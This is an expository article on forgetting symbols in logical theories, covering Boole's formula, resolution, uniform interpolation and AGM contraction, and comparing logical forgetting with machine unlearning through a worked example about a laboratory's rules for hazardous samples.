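# Forgetting concepts in logical theories, and its use for machine unlearning

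## Logical theories, their symbols, and the aim of unlearning

In logic and artificial intelligence, *forgetting* a symbol means replacing a logical theory with its strongest consequence that does not depend on that symbol. The result keeps what the theory implies about everything else. *Machine unlearning* has a related aim, but it changes a trained model, such as a neural network, so that the model no longer carries chosen data, facts or abilities. Researchers still disagree about what would count as successful unlearning, which is one reason to compare it with logical forgetting, where the definition is exact.

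### A small theory

Suppose that a laboratory keeps rules about a sample. Four statements about the sample matter:

- *a*: it contains agent A
- *h*: it is hazardous
- *b*: it needs a sealed cabinet
- *c*: it has a clearance certificate

Each letter stands for a *proposition*, a statement that is either true or false and whose inner structure the logic ignores. The laboratory accepts three sentences:

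1. *a* → *h* (if the sample contains agent A, it is hazardous)
2. *h* → *b* (if it is hazardous, it needs a sealed cabinet)
3. *h* ∨ *c* (it is hazardous or has a clearance certificate, or both)

We call this theory T. The arrow means "if … then", and a sentence of this form is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The signs ∨, ∧ and ¬ mean "or", "and" and "not". These signs belong to the logic and are shared by every theory. The letters *a*, *h*, *b* and *c* are specific to this theory and make up its *signature*, the set of non-logical symbols it uses.

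A *theory* is a set of sentences that someone takes as true, together with everything that follows from them. In *A Knowledge Level Account of Forgetting*, Delgrande (2017) similarly calls the sentences in an agent's "knowledge base" its explicit beliefs, and whatever it can derive from them its implicit beliefs. Forgetting is difficult because of the implicit beliefs.

To say what follows from T, logicians look at its models. A *model* here is an assignment of true or false to the letters that makes every sentence of the theory true, and is unrelated to the trained models of machine learning. Four letters allow sixteen assignments. If *h* is true, the second sentence forces *b* to be true and leaves *a* and *c* free, which gives four models. If *h* is false, the first sentence forces *a* to be false, the third forces *c* to be true, and *b* is free, which gives two more.

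| *a* | *h* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | true | true | false |
| false | true | true | true |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | true |

A sentence is a *consequence* of T if it is true in all six rows. Both *a* → *b* and *b* ∨ *c* are consequences, though neither is on the laboratory's list. For example, *a* → *b* is a consequence because *b* is true in both rows where *a* is true. But *b* alone is not a consequence, because it is false in the last row. We can also derive *a* → *b* without the table by chaining the first two sentences of T. In the standard proof systems of classical logic, a sentence has a proof from a theory exactly when it is true in every model of the theory.

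Two sentences are *equivalent* if they have the same models. For example, *h* ∨ *c* is equivalent to ¬*h* → *c*, which means "if the sample is not hazardous, it has a certificate". A sentence is *independent* of a symbol if it is equivalent to a sentence that does not contain that symbol. A symbol can therefore appear in a theory that does not depend on it. For example, *b* ∧ (*h* ∨ ¬*h*) contains *h* but is independent of it, because the sentence is equivalent to *b*.

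One theory is *stronger* than another, and the other *weaker*, if it implies the other but is not implied by it. T is stronger than *a* → *b* because every model of T satisfies *a* → *b*, while the assignment that makes all four letters false satisfies *a* → *b* but violates the third sentence of T. In general, a stronger theory rules out more assignments. T rules out ten of the sixteen, and *a* → *b* rules out only four. The strongest theory is the contradiction, ⊥, which no assignment satisfies and from which everything follows. The weakest is ⊤, which every assignment satisfies and which gives no information. "The strongest consequence of T that does not depend on *h*" is then the sentence that follows from T, is independent of *h*, and implies every other such sentence. It is unique up to equivalence, and here it amounts to *a* → *b* together with *b* ∨ *c*.

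### Concepts, roles and other ways of writing knowledge down

T describes a single sample. To describe thousands, a laboratory needs *predicates*, which are symbols for properties of things and for relations between things. In first-order logic, T's first rule becomes ∀x (ContainsA(x) → Hazardous(x)), "for every x, if x contains agent A, then x is hazardous". A predicate can also take two arguments, as in StoredWith(x, y). *A Brief Survey on Forgetting from a Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Perspective*, by Eiter and Kern-Isberner, uses a textbook example of the same form, in which "Socrates is mortal" follows from "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal".

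Because of this extra reach, no algorithm can decide, for every first-order theory and sentence, whether the sentence follows from the theory. This is one reason researchers developed *description logics*, which are typically fragments of first-order logic in which an algorithm can answer such questions (Jung, Koopmann and Knorr, 2025). Biologists and physicians use description logics to organise the vocabulary of their fields, and OWL, the web's standard language for ontologies, is based on them.

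A description logic calls one-place predicates *concepts* (classes of things) and two-place predicates *roles*. The basic one, ALC, builds complex concepts out of simple ones. Let A and B be any two concepts and R any role (this A is not the agent in T). Four expressions carry most of the weight:

- A ⊓ B, read "A and B": the things that are both A and B.
- ¬A, read "not A": the things that are not A.
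- ∃R.A, read "R some A": the things that stand in the relation R to at least one A.
- ∀R.A, read "R only A": the things that stand in the relation R to nothing except A's.

If A is Hazardous and R is storedWith, then ∃storedWith.Hazardous is the class of things that share storage with at least one hazardous thing, and ∀storedWith.Hazardous is the class of things that share storage only with hazardous things. A sample alone in its cabinet belongs to ∀storedWith.Hazardous, because nothing non-hazardous is stored with it, but it does not belong to ∃storedWith.Hazardous. ALC also includes A ⊔ B ("A or B"), ⊤ (the class of everything) and ⊥ (the empty class).

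An axiom C ⊑ D means that every C is a D. In an example from Jung and colleagues, Car ⊑ ∃hasPart.PrimeMover means that every car has some part that is a prime mover, and Car ⊓ ∃hasPart.ElectricMotor ⊑ ElectricCar means that every car with an electric motor as a part is an electric car. If we add the facts that a particular thing is a car, that it has a particular part, and that this part is an electric motor, it follows that the car is electric. An *ontology* is a theory of this kind, made of general axioms (its *TBox*) and statements about individuals (its *ABox*).

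A *rule program* is a list of if-then rules from which a computer derives facts. Its rules may use a "not" that means "there is no ground to believe". In Eiter and Kern-Isberner's example, one rule lets the program derive that a student is single if nothing shows that the student is married. Given only that Sam is a student, the program derives that Sam is single. If we add the fact that Sam is married, it no longer does. In first-order and description logic, by contrast, adding sentences never cancels earlier consequences. A *knowledge graph* is a large collection of facts of the form (subject, relation, object), such as (sample 17, storedWith, sample 18), sometimes with general rules added.

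### From Boole's middle terms to "Forget It!"

The idea of removing a symbol from a theory while keeping what it helped to prove is as old as mathematical logic. George Boole's chapter *Of Elimination*, in *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought* (1854), begins with the observation that in ordinary reasoning some elements of the premises should not appear in the conclusion. Traditional logic called these elements "middle terms", and they enter the premises only to help connect the others. In T, the proposition *h* is a middle term between *a* and *b*. The laboratory classes agent A as hazardous, and hazardous things go in sealed cabinets, so samples with agent A go in sealed cabinets. This conclusion can be stated without the word "hazardous". Boole gave a general rule for eliminating such terms, which is still the usual way to compute forgetting in propositional logic.

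The name came much later, in 1994, when Fangzhen Lin and Raymond Reiter published "Forget It!", which Delgrande thinks is quite possibly the best-known paper on the subject. It covers two operations in first-order logic, forgetting a single fact and forgetting a whole relation. Lin and Reiter wanted an agent in a changing world to be able to update its knowledge, dropping what concerns earlier actions and earlier states of the world without losing what it knows about the present and possible futures. Other researchers then extended forgetting to rule programs, description logics and planning, mostly to get a smaller theory that answers the same relevant questions. Secrecy was also a motive. Jung and colleagues mention someone who wants to publish a knowledge base without disclosing anything about a private part of its vocabulary, which is already close to the purpose of unlearning.

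### Unlearning, from personal data to hazardous knowledge

Machine unlearning arose separately, from the problem that deleting data can leave its effects in a system. Cao and Yang (2015) coined the term in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*. They had noticed that information spreads through a computer system in derived forms, which they called its *lineage*. For example, a member of their laboratory lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the television show "Jeopardy!", and the owner's phone kept receiving news of the show even after he had deleted the search record. Cao and Yang wanted a system to remove data and lineage together, so that afterwards it would run "as if the data had never existed". Their reasons were privacy, security (an attacker may have planted false examples in the training data) and usability (as with the laptop).

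The obvious method, deleting the unwanted data and retraining from scratch, is slow. Cao and Yang report that retraining one detector of malicious JavaScript to remove a single polluted sample took over a day. They rewrote the learning algorithm so that it depended on the data only through a few sums. They could then remove the sample by subtracting its contribution from those sums, which took less than a second. In later work, retraining remains the ideal. If D is the training set and S the part to remove, an unlearning method should produce a model that is statistically nearly indistinguishable from one trained on D without S.

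Early research on unlearning mostly responded to the law, above all the European "right to be forgotten", and aimed to remove a person's data. More recently, researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge. As models grew more capable, developers began to worry that a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Training a model to refuse such requests leaves the knowledge inside it, and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that carefully crafted prompts can get around safety measures. If the model no longer had the knowledge, such prompts could not draw it out.

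*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) turned this hope into a test that researchers still use. *ICCU* (2026), which proposes a newer unlearning method, counts 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry in the test. The benchmark sorts knowledge into three levels: general biology and computer security, which should stay; knowledge such as reverse genetics or the reverse engineering of software, which the benchmark tests and unlearning should remove; and direct instructions for a weapon or an attack on a power grid, which are the hazard itself. This scheme assumes that a person or a model can get from the middle level to the hazard, so designing it required thinking about what follows from what, as well as which facts to forbid. Barez and colleagues add that a model may combine pieces of information that look harmless into something harmful, and that the same pieces have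 good uses.

With a concept as the target, retraining without a few chosen examples is no longer an adequate ideal. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, illustrate why with a toy data set of shapes. Remove two circles and a star from the training data, and a retrained model may fail on the star, because few stars remain, yet still classify the two circles correctly, because it has learned about circles from all the others. The influence of the two examples is gone and the concept of a circle is intact. To remove the concept, they suggest, one should aim at a model that never saw any example of it, though they concede that in practice nobody may be able to list every example. (Others, among them Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would keep the word "unlearning" for the deletion of specified data.)

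A concept is hard to locate in a neural network, but in a logical theory it has a symbol. If a system's knowledge consists of sentences, we can therefore ask precisely what must change for the system to no longer have a given concept. Removing the word is not enough. If we replace *h* throughout T with a fresh letter *k*, the laboratory draws all the same conclusions under another name. It is also not obvious that the conclusions that never mention *h* should go. A laboratory that has lost the notion of a hazard, but still puts every sample with agent A in a sealed cabinet, has kept something it worked out using that notion. Whether this is harmless depends on what *a* and *b* stand for.

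## Forgetting as the strongest consequence without the symbol

### When a sentence depends on a symbol

To say what the laboratory keeps when it loses the notion of a hazard, we first need a test for whether a sentence depends on *h*, whatever its wording. One test is to switch the value of *h* in an assignment and leave the other letters alone. This never changes the truth value of *b* ∧ (*h* ∨ ¬*h*), but it can change that of T. For example, T is true when *c* is true and the other three letters are false, but switching *h* to true makes T false because *h* → *b* fails.

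Lang, Liberatore and Marquis (2011) show in *Propositional Independence* that a sentence passes this test exactly when it is independent of *h*, meaning equivalent to some sentence without *h*. Any sentence equivalent to one without *h* passes, because switching *h* cannot affect a sentence that does not contain it. For the converse, let φ[*h*/⊤] and φ[*h*/⊥] be the sentences we get by replacing every *h* in φ with ⊤ and ⊥ respectively. If switching *h* never changes the truth value of φ, then φ is equivalent to φ[*h*/⊤], which does not contain *h*.

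It follows that φ is independent of *h* exactly when φ[*h*/⊤] and φ[*h*/⊥] are equivalent. For *b* ∧ (*h* ∨ ¬*h*), both are equivalent to *b*. Independence can be harder to spot, as in (*p* → (*q* ∧ *r*)) ∧ (*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ (*q* → *r*), an example from *Interpolation in Classical Propositional Logic* (Koopmann, Wernhard and Wolter, 2025). The letter *p* occurs in two of the three parts, and neither part is trivial, yet the whole is equivalent to *q* ∧ *r*. Lang and colleagues prove that testing a sentence for independence is, in general, as hard as testing whether a sentence is true under every assignment, a problem for which nobody knows a fast general algorithm.

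### The definition

Let F be a sentence that is independent of *h*. F is a result of forgetting *h* in T if it meets two conditions:

1. T implies F.
2. F implies every consequence of T that is independent of *h*.

Condition 1 ensures that forgetting adds nothing, and condition 2 ensures that it loses no more than necessary. F must also be independent of *h*. Without this requirement, T would be a result of forgetting *h* in T, since T implies itself and all its consequences.

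Any two results of forgetting *h* from T are equivalent. Suppose F and G are both results. G is a consequence of T and is independent of *h*, so F implies G by condition 2. G implies F by the same argument with F and G swapped. We can therefore call it *the* result of forgetting and write it forget(T, *h*), though it can be worded in many ways.

In propositional logic with finitely many letters, a counting argument shows that a result always exists. Removing *h* leaves three letters, which have eight possible truth assignments. A sentence either allows or rules out each assignment, so there are at most 2⁸ = 256 non-equivalent sentences in *a*, *b* and *c*. Eight of these follow from T, among them ⊤, *a* → *b* and *b* ∨ *c*. Joining all eight with "and" gives a sentence that meets both conditions. The argument does not work for logics with infinitely many non-equivalent sentences, where a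 theory may have no such finite result.

Zhang and Zhou proposed four conditions for forgetting in a modal logic (a logic with operators for necessity and possibility). Three of them correspond to the requirements above. The other is that forgetting must not add any consequence that is independent of the symbol. Delgrande shows that the four conditions together characterise forgetting in any logic that fits his framework. He also notes that the additional condition is redundant, because if T implies F, then T already implies everything that F implies.

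### Boole's formula

Boole's rule gives a direct way to compute the result. For a sentence φ and a letter *p*,

forget(φ, *p*) = φ[*p*/⊤] ∨ φ[*p*/⊥].

If the theory has several sentences, we first join them into one with "and". Someone who cannot mention *p* can still say that the other letters are either as φ requires when *p* is true or as φ requires when *p* is false.

Boole's formula meets this definition. It does not contain *p*, so it is independent of *p*. It also follows from φ. Suppose an assignment makes φ true. If *p* is true, φ[*p*/⊤] has the same truth value as φ, so it is true. If *p* is false, φ[*p*/⊥] is true for the same reason. Finally, the formula implies every consequence ψ of φ that is independent of *p*. We may assume that ψ does not contain *p*, since we can replace it with an equivalent sentence that does not. Take an assignment that makes Boole's formula true. If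 φ[*p*/⊤] is true, set *p* to true and leave the other letters unchanged. Then φ is true, and therefore so is ψ. Since ψ does not contain *p*, it was already true before the change. If φ[*p*/⊥] is true, the same argument works with *p* set to false.

The proof does not depend on how φ is written. Under any assignment, φ[*p*/⊤] has the truth value φ would have if *p* were set to true, so equivalent formulas give equivalent results. This is special to propositional logic, and the substitution can give the wrong result when a symbol occurs within the scope of a quantifier.

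For T, the substitutions are as follows.

| Sentence of T | with *h* true | with *h* false |
|---|---|---|
| *a* → *h* | ⊤ | ¬*a* |
| *h* → *b* | *b* | ⊤ |
| *h* ∨ *c* | ⊤ | *c* |
| all three together | *b* | ¬*a* ∧ *c* |

Boole's formula is therefore *b* ∨ (¬*a* ∧ *c*). Distributing "or" over "and" gives (¬*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*), which is the same as (*a* → *b*) ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*). The laboratory has lost all three of its original sentences, but it still has the rules that samples with agent A need a sealed cabinet and that every sample needs a sealed cabinet or has a certificate.

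Replacing a list of rules with one long "or" is awkward in a large theory. Eiter and Kern-Isberner describe a variant that keeps the list and also works for infinite theories. We set *p* to true in one copy of the theory and to false in another, then use "or" to join each sentence of the first copy to each sentence of the second. For T this makes nine pairs. Seven contain ⊤ and are trivially true, and the other two are *b* ∨ ¬*a* and *b* ∨ *c*.

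### Resolution and other ways to compute the result

A *clause* is a disjunction of letters and negated letters. T consists of the clauses ¬*a* ∨ *h*, ¬*h* ∨ *b* and *h* ∨ *c*. The *resolution rule* takes two clauses C ∨ *p* and D ∨ ¬*p* and derives C ∨ D, their *resolvent*. The rule is sound because D must hold if *p* is true, and C must hold if *p* is false.

To forget *h* by resolution, we add every resolvent on *h* and then drop every clause that contains *h*. In T, resolving ¬*a* ∨ *h* with ¬*h* ∨ *b* gives ¬*a* ∨ *b*, and resolving *h* ∨ *c* with ¬*h* ∨ *b* gives *b* ∨ *c*. All three original clauses contain *h*, so we drop them, which leaves (¬*a* ∨ *b*) ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*), as before. If we dropped them without adding the resolvents, no clauses would remain.

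Resolution on *p* agrees with Boole's formula in general. We can discard any clause that contains both *p* and ¬*p*, since it is always true, and sort the others into clauses C ∨ *p*, clauses D ∨ ¬*p*, and the rest, R. If *p* is true, the clauses C ∨ *p* are satisfied and the clauses D ∨ ¬*p* reduce to the D's. If *p* is false, the clauses D ∨ ¬*p* are satisfied and the clauses C ∨ *p* reduce to the C's. Boole's formula is therefore equivalent to R together with "all the C's or all the D's". Multiplying this out gives every combination C ∨ D, and these are the resolvents.

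Resolution also makes it easy to see when forgetting a symbol leaves nothing in its place. Eiter and Kern-Isberner use a small theory with three rules: serve red or white wine, serve white with fish, and serve red with beef. The symbol *fish* occurs only in the clause ¬*fish* ∨ *white*, so there is nothing to resolve that clause with. Forgetting *fish* removes that rule and leaves the other two unchanged. Unlike *h* in T, *fish* is not a middle term, and no conclusion about the other letters depended on it.

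If a theory contains all its *prime implicates*, we can forget a symbol by deleting every clause that contains it. A prime implicate is a clause that follows from the theory but would no longer follow if we removed any of its literals. T has five prime implicates, which are its own three clauses plus ¬*a* ∨ *b* and *b* ∨ *c*. Deleting those that contain *h* gives the result of forgetting *h*. The hard part is finding the prime implicates, because there may be exponentially many.

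Lang and colleagues can use the same list to compute a finer operation, *literal forgetting*, which removes a letter only where it occurs unnegated, or only where it occurs negated. If we delete only the two of T's five prime implicates in which *h* is unnegated, we keep ¬*h* ∨ *b*, ¬*a* ∨ *b* and *b* ∨ *c*. The laboratory still has a rule for handling hazardous samples, but it can no longer conclude that a sample is hazardous from what it knows about agents and certificates.

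Another safe form is *disjunctive normal form*, a disjunction of conjunctions. In this form T is (*h* ∧ *b*) ∨ (¬*h* ∧ ¬*a* ∧ *c*). Removing *h* and ¬*h* gives *b* ∨ (¬*a* ∧ *c*), which is Boole's result. Koopmann and colleagues prove that this always works once we discard any conjunction that contains both a letter and its negation. They also show that it can fail in other forms. Removing *q* from (*p* ∨ *q*) ∧ ¬*p* leaves the contradiction *p* ∧ ¬*p*, which does not follow from the original sentence.

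Doherty and Szałas (2023), in *Dual Forgetting Operators in the Context of Weakest Sufficient and Strongest Necessary Conditions*, prefer a lemma that Wilhelm Ackermann proved, because it often gives shorter results. To apply it to T, we first rewrite *h* ∨ *c* as ¬*c* → *h*, so that two of T's sentences together amount to (*a* ∨ ¬*c*) → *h*. The remaining sentence, *h* → *b*, is easiest to satisfy when *h* is false. So if any value of *h* makes T true, T also holds when *h* has the same truth value as *a* ∨ ¬*c*. Replacing *h* with *a* ∨ ¬*c* in *h* → *b* gives (*a* ∨ ¬*c*) → *b*, which means that a sample that contains agent A or lacks a certificate needs a sealed cabinet. This is equivalent to the earlier result, and we did not have to write T out twice.

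### Models, consequences and interpolants

Lin and Reiter defined forgetting through models. In propositional logic, the models of forget(T, *h*) are all the assignments that agree with some model of T on every letter except possibly *h*. T has six models, and forgetting *h* adds four more. In one of the new models, *a* and *b* are true while *h* and *c* are false, so the sample contains agent A but is not hazardous. Boole's formula has the same ten models, because it is true at an assignment exactly when φ is true there or becomes true once we switch the truth value of *p*. For a predicate such as Hazardous, Lin and Reiter's definition compares models that contain the same things and differ at most in which of those things are hazardous.

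Delgrande uses consequences instead. Let σ be the signature of a theory Γ and ρ the set of symbols to forget. Write Cn(Γ) for the set of all consequences of Γ, and L(σ∖ρ) for the set of sentences that use only the remaining symbols. His definition is then

F(Γ, ρ) = Cn(Γ) ∩ L(σ∖ρ).

To forget a set of symbols, we first draw all the conclusions of the theory and then keep those that do not contain the symbols. Deleting the sentences that contain the symbols before drawing conclusions would also lose whatever those sentences helped to prove. The definition applies to any logic that meets three conditions: every sentence of a theory follows from the theory, whatever follows from the theory's consequences also follows from the theory, and adding sentences never cancels a consequence.

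In this version, the result is usually an infinite set of sentences in a smaller language, which does not contain *h* ∨ ¬*h*. To stay in the old language, Delgrande takes all the result's consequences in that language. They include sentences such as *b* ∨ *c* ∨ *h*, but none that gives any information about *h*. He concludes in an earlier paper, *Towards a Knowledge Level Analysis of Forgetting* (2015), that forgetting removes the ability to express information about a domain rather than the information itself. This needs qualifying for T, because the laboratory keeps every conclusion it can still express, but nobody could work out from those conclusions that agent A had counted as hazardous.

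The *uniform interpolant* comes from a different line of research. The logician William Craig showed that if φ implies ψ, some sentence follows from φ, implies ψ, and uses only symbols that the two share. Koopmann and colleagues give the example of *p* ∧ *q* ∧ *r*, which implies *s* → (*p* ∨ *q*). Up to equivalence, four sentences meet Craig's conditions: *p* ∧ *q*, *p*, *q* and *p* ∨ *q*. A uniform interpolant depends only on φ and the symbols we want to keep, and it works for every ψ that φ implies and that shares no other symbols with φ. If we keep *p* and *q*, it is *p* ∧ *q*, the strongest of the four. For T and the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, it is (*a* → *b*) ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*). In their survey of knowledge representation, Jung and colleagues write that forgetting is most commonly defined in a way that is equivalent to uniform interpolation.

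In propositional logic with a finite signature, all these definitions agree. If we remove the column for *h* from the table of T's models and merge repeated rows, five assignments to *a*, *b* and *c* remain. Any set of assignments to these symbols is described exactly by some propositional sentence. The sentence for these five is the uniform interpolant, and its consequences are the set that Delgrande defines. Delgrande proves that his definition agrees with the model-based one in every logic where, after we ignore some symbols in a theory's models, some set of sentences describes exactly the models that remain. In other logics, such as first-order logic, the definitions can differ, and a uniform interpolant may not exist even though Delgrande's set of consequences always does.

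Delgrande therefore regards Boole's formula as a way to compute forgetting in propositional logic, not as the definition of forgetting. He compares it to resolution, which can test whether a set of clauses is satisfiable but does not define satisfiability. In support, he argues that the formula gives incorrect results in modal logic, and that it makes no sense for many rule programs, because joining two of them with "or" does not give a program of the same kind.

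### General properties

Several properties follow quickly from the definition or from Boole's formula:

- The order of forgetting does not matter, because either order leaves the consequences that contain neither symbol.
- A theory is satisfiable exactly when the result is, because ⊥ contains no letters and so follows from both or from neither.
- Equivalent theories give equivalent results, because they have the same consequences.
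- If φ implies ψ, then forget(φ, *p*) implies forget(ψ, *p*), because forget(ψ, *p*) is a consequence of φ that is independent of *p*.
- Forgetting distributes over "or", because substituting in φ ∨ ψ gives the same four disjuncts as substituting in φ and ψ separately.

We can check on T that the order of forgetting doesn't matter. Forgetting *h* first gives (*a* → *b*) ∧ (*b* ∨ *c*), which is ⊤ when *b* is true, so forgetting *b* next gives ⊤. Forgetting *b* first gives (*a* → *h*) ∧ (*h* ∨ *c*), and forgetting *h* next also gives ⊤. Once both symbols are forgotten, the theory no longer restricts *a* and *c*.

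Forgetting does not distribute over "and". If we forget *h* separately in each sentence of T, every sentence becomes ⊤, because *a* → *h* and *h* ∨ *c* are true whenever *h* is true, and *h* → *b* is true whenever *h* is false. We lose the conclusion *a* → *b* because it follows only from two sentences together. In general, forget(φ ∧ ψ, *p*) implies forget(φ, *p*) ∧ forget(ψ, *p*), but the reverse can fail.

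The order of forgetting and pooling therefore matters when different people hold parts of a theory. Suppose one office has the rules *a* → *h* and *h* ∨ *c*, and another has *h* → *b*. If each forgets *h* before they pool their rules, nothing remains. If they pool the rules first, they keep *a* → *b* and *b* ∨ *c*. As an exception, Lang and colleagues show that forget(φ ∧ ψ, *p*) is equivalent to φ ∧ forget(ψ, *p*) when φ is independent of *p*. We can therefore set aside the sentences that do not contain *p* and work only on the others.

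### How large the result can become

Forgetting weakens a theory, but can also make it much longer. Boole's formula contains two copies of φ, so forgetting each letter roughly doubles the length. Forgetting *n* letters gives 2ⁿ copies of φ before simplification, which is more than a million for twenty letters. With resolution, if *p* is unnegated in *m* clauses and negated in *k*, up to *m* × *k* resolvents replace those *m* + *k* clauses. T shrinks from three clauses to two, but ten clauses containing *p* and ten containing ¬*p* could become a hundred.

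Repeated forgetting can compound this growth. Suppose the laboratory distinguishes *n* kinds of hazard, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, and knows that the sample has at least one of them, *h*₁ ∨ … ∨ *h*ₙ. Each kind requires two precautions, *h*ᵢ → *p*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ → *q*ᵢ. This theory has 2*n* + 1 clauses. Forgetting *h*₁ by resolution replaces the long clause with two, one with *p*₁ in place of *h*₁ and the other with *q*₁. Forgetting *h*₂ turns these two into four, and so on. After all *n* steps there are 2ⁿ clauses, one for each way of choosing either *p*ᵢ or *q*ᵢ for every *i*. For *n* = 20, the theory grows from 41 clauses to 1,048,576.

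A better algorithm could not shorten this list of clauses. The result is equivalent to (*p*₁ ∧ *q*₁) ∨ … ∨ (*p*ₙ ∧ *q*ₙ), and Koopmann and colleagues point out that every clause form of this sentence has at least 2ⁿ clauses. The growth in this example comes from requiring clauses, since the sentence is short when written with "or" on the outside, as above.

A cleverer choice of form probably cannot always avoid this growth in size. If we forget every letter of a theory, only ⊤ or ⊥ remains, depending on whether the theory was satisfiable. Eiter and Kern-Isberner use this to argue that some intermediate result must be exponentially large, even with simplification after every step, unless P = NP (that is, unless we can quickly solve every problem whose solutions we can quickly check). Strictly, the argument shows only that the size cannot stay within a polynomial bound when each step is fast,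 which is weaker than exponential growth. It also leaves open whether a short result exists but is hard to find. Lang and colleagues consider it very unlikely that every result has a representation of polynomial size. According to Koopmann and colleagues, no known method guarantees results of less than exponential size, and there may be none.

Forgetting takes little computation when a sentence is in certain forms. In disjunctive normal form, it only removes letters, so the sentence never grows. The same holds for a more compact form that Adnan Darwiche studied, in which the parts of every "and" have no letters in common, and there forgetting takes time proportional to the length of the sentence. But converting a theory into such a form can take a lot of computation. For example, (*p*₁ ∨ *q*₁) ∧ … ∧ (*p*ₙ ∨ *q*ₙ) needs at least 2ⁿ conjunctions in disjunctive normal form. We can convert any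 sentence into clauses quickly if we allow new letters as abbreviations, but then we have to forget those letters as well. Lang and colleagues suggest that the computation can be worthwhile for someone who expects many questions about the remaining letters, because they can forget the others once and answer every question from the result.

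## How forgetting differs from deletion, contraction and dual forgetting

Forgetting *h* leaves the laboratory with *a* → *b* and *b* ∨ *c*. Other ways of removing something from T can leave the laboratory with no formulas, a choice of theories, or claims that do not follow from T.

### Deleting the sentences that mention a symbol

The simplest alternative to forgetting is to delete every sentence that mentions *h*. This leaves nothing in T, so the laboratory also loses *a* → *b* and *b* ∨ *c*, although neither is about hazards.

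Deletion also depends on how the theory is written. If the laboratory had listed *a* → *b* as a fourth sentence, T would have the same models, but deletion would keep that sentence. In a smaller example from Delgrande, deleting the sentences that mention *b* from the pair *a*, ¬*b* leaves *a*, but deleting them from the single sentence *a* ∧ ¬*b* leaves nothing. Deletion can therefore lose conclusions unrelated to the symbol and keep conclusions that someone derived using the symbol and then wrote down.

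Deletion gives the right result in *first-degree entailment*, a logic in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. Delgrande proves that to forget a symbol in this logic, we only need to write the theory as clauses and delete those that contain the symbol. One set of clauses implies another only if each clause of the second set contains all the literals of some clause of the first. The clause ¬*a* ∨ *b* does not contain any of T's three clauses, so *a* → *b* does not follow from T in this logic, and neither does *b* ∨ *c*. Deletion is enough because rules cannot be chained together here, so the conclusions it would lose in classical logic never followed from the theory.

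### Giving up a belief

Suppose instead that the laboratory wants to keep its vocabulary but no longer trusts *a* → *b*. It cannot simply cross this sentence off its list, because the sentence only follows from others there. Removing a chosen sentence from a body of beliefs is called *contraction*, and the standard theory of it is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. AGM treats a body of beliefs as a set K that already contains all its own consequences, and sets out conditions, or *postulates*, for a reasonable contraction. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) gives their number as eight and the idea behind them as minimal change, meaning that K should change as little as possible. Five of them carry most of the content. If we contract K by a sentence φ, then:

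- *Inclusion*: the result contains no new beliefs.
- *Success*: φ is no longer a belief, unless it is a logical truth.
- *Vacuity*: if φ was not a belief, nothing changes.
- *Preservation*: equivalent sentences give equivalent results.
- *Recovery*: adding φ back restores all the old beliefs.

To contract T by *a* → *b*, we have to allow at least one assignment in which *a* is true and *b* is false. To change as little as possible, we allow only one. The four candidates differ in the values of *h* and *c*. If we allow the one where *h* and *c* are both true, the laboratory keeps *a* → *h* and *h* ∨ *c* but weakens *h* → *b*. Hazardous samples still need a sealed cabinet, except for certified ones that contain agent A. If we allow the one where *h* is false and *c* is true, the laboratory keeps *h* → *b* and *h* ∨ *c* but weakens *a* → *h*. It can then infer that a sample with agent A is hazardous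 only if it also knows that the sample needs a sealed cabinet. In the other two candidates *c* is false, so the laboratory also loses *b* ∨ *c* if we allow either of them.

In AGM terms, the four resulting theories are *remainders*. A contraction selects one or more remainders and keeps the sentences common to all those selected, so there are fifteen possible results, one for each non-empty selection. If we select all four, the laboratory loses *b* ∨ *c* and all three of its original sentences along with *a* → *b*.

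T does not determine whether the laboratory should doubt that agent A is hazardous or that hazardous samples need a cabinet. Delgrande makes this the main difference between contraction and forgetting. Contraction reduces what the laboratory believes, and its result depends on what the sentences mean and which of them someone has better reason to keep. In Delgrande's example, a person who learns that a friend has no bicycle might also stop believing that the friend has a bicycle repair kit. The postulates for contraction therefore describe a class of operators. Forgetting reduces what the laboratory can express and needs no such judgement, because the theory and the symbol determine the result.

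Forgetting and contraction also act on different parts of T. Contracting by *a* → *b* removes a conclusion that forgetting *h* preserves. The contraction that weakens only *h* → *b* preserves *a* → *h* and *h* ∨ *c*, which forgetting *h* removes. Contracting by *h* leaves T unchanged by vacuity, because *h* is false in two of T's models and so T does not imply it. T does not imply ¬*h* either, so contracting by ¬*h* also changes nothing. A laboratory that tried to give up every belief about whether the sample is hazardous would therefore keep all its rules about hazards, because it has no such belief.

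Delgrande allows that forgetting and contraction may converge for single letters, and cites a proof by Nayak, Chen and Lin that forgetting a letter satisfies the AGM postulates. That result needs a condition. Forgetting *h* changes T even though T does not imply *h*, and this violates the vacuity postulate. Forgetting and contraction can agree when a theory asserts the letter outright. For example, forgetting *h* in *h* ∧ *b* gives *b*, and so does one of the permitted contractions by *h*.

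Forgetting is also a poor substitute for contraction when correcting a theory. Suppose a knowledge base contains the statement that hummingbirds arrive in British Columbia when the salmonberry flowers, but because of climate change they now arrive when the blackcurrant flowers. Some researchers have proposed forgetting the symbols that appear in the new information and then adding that information. Delgrande objects that forgetting "hummingbird" would also remove information about the birds' size and colouring.

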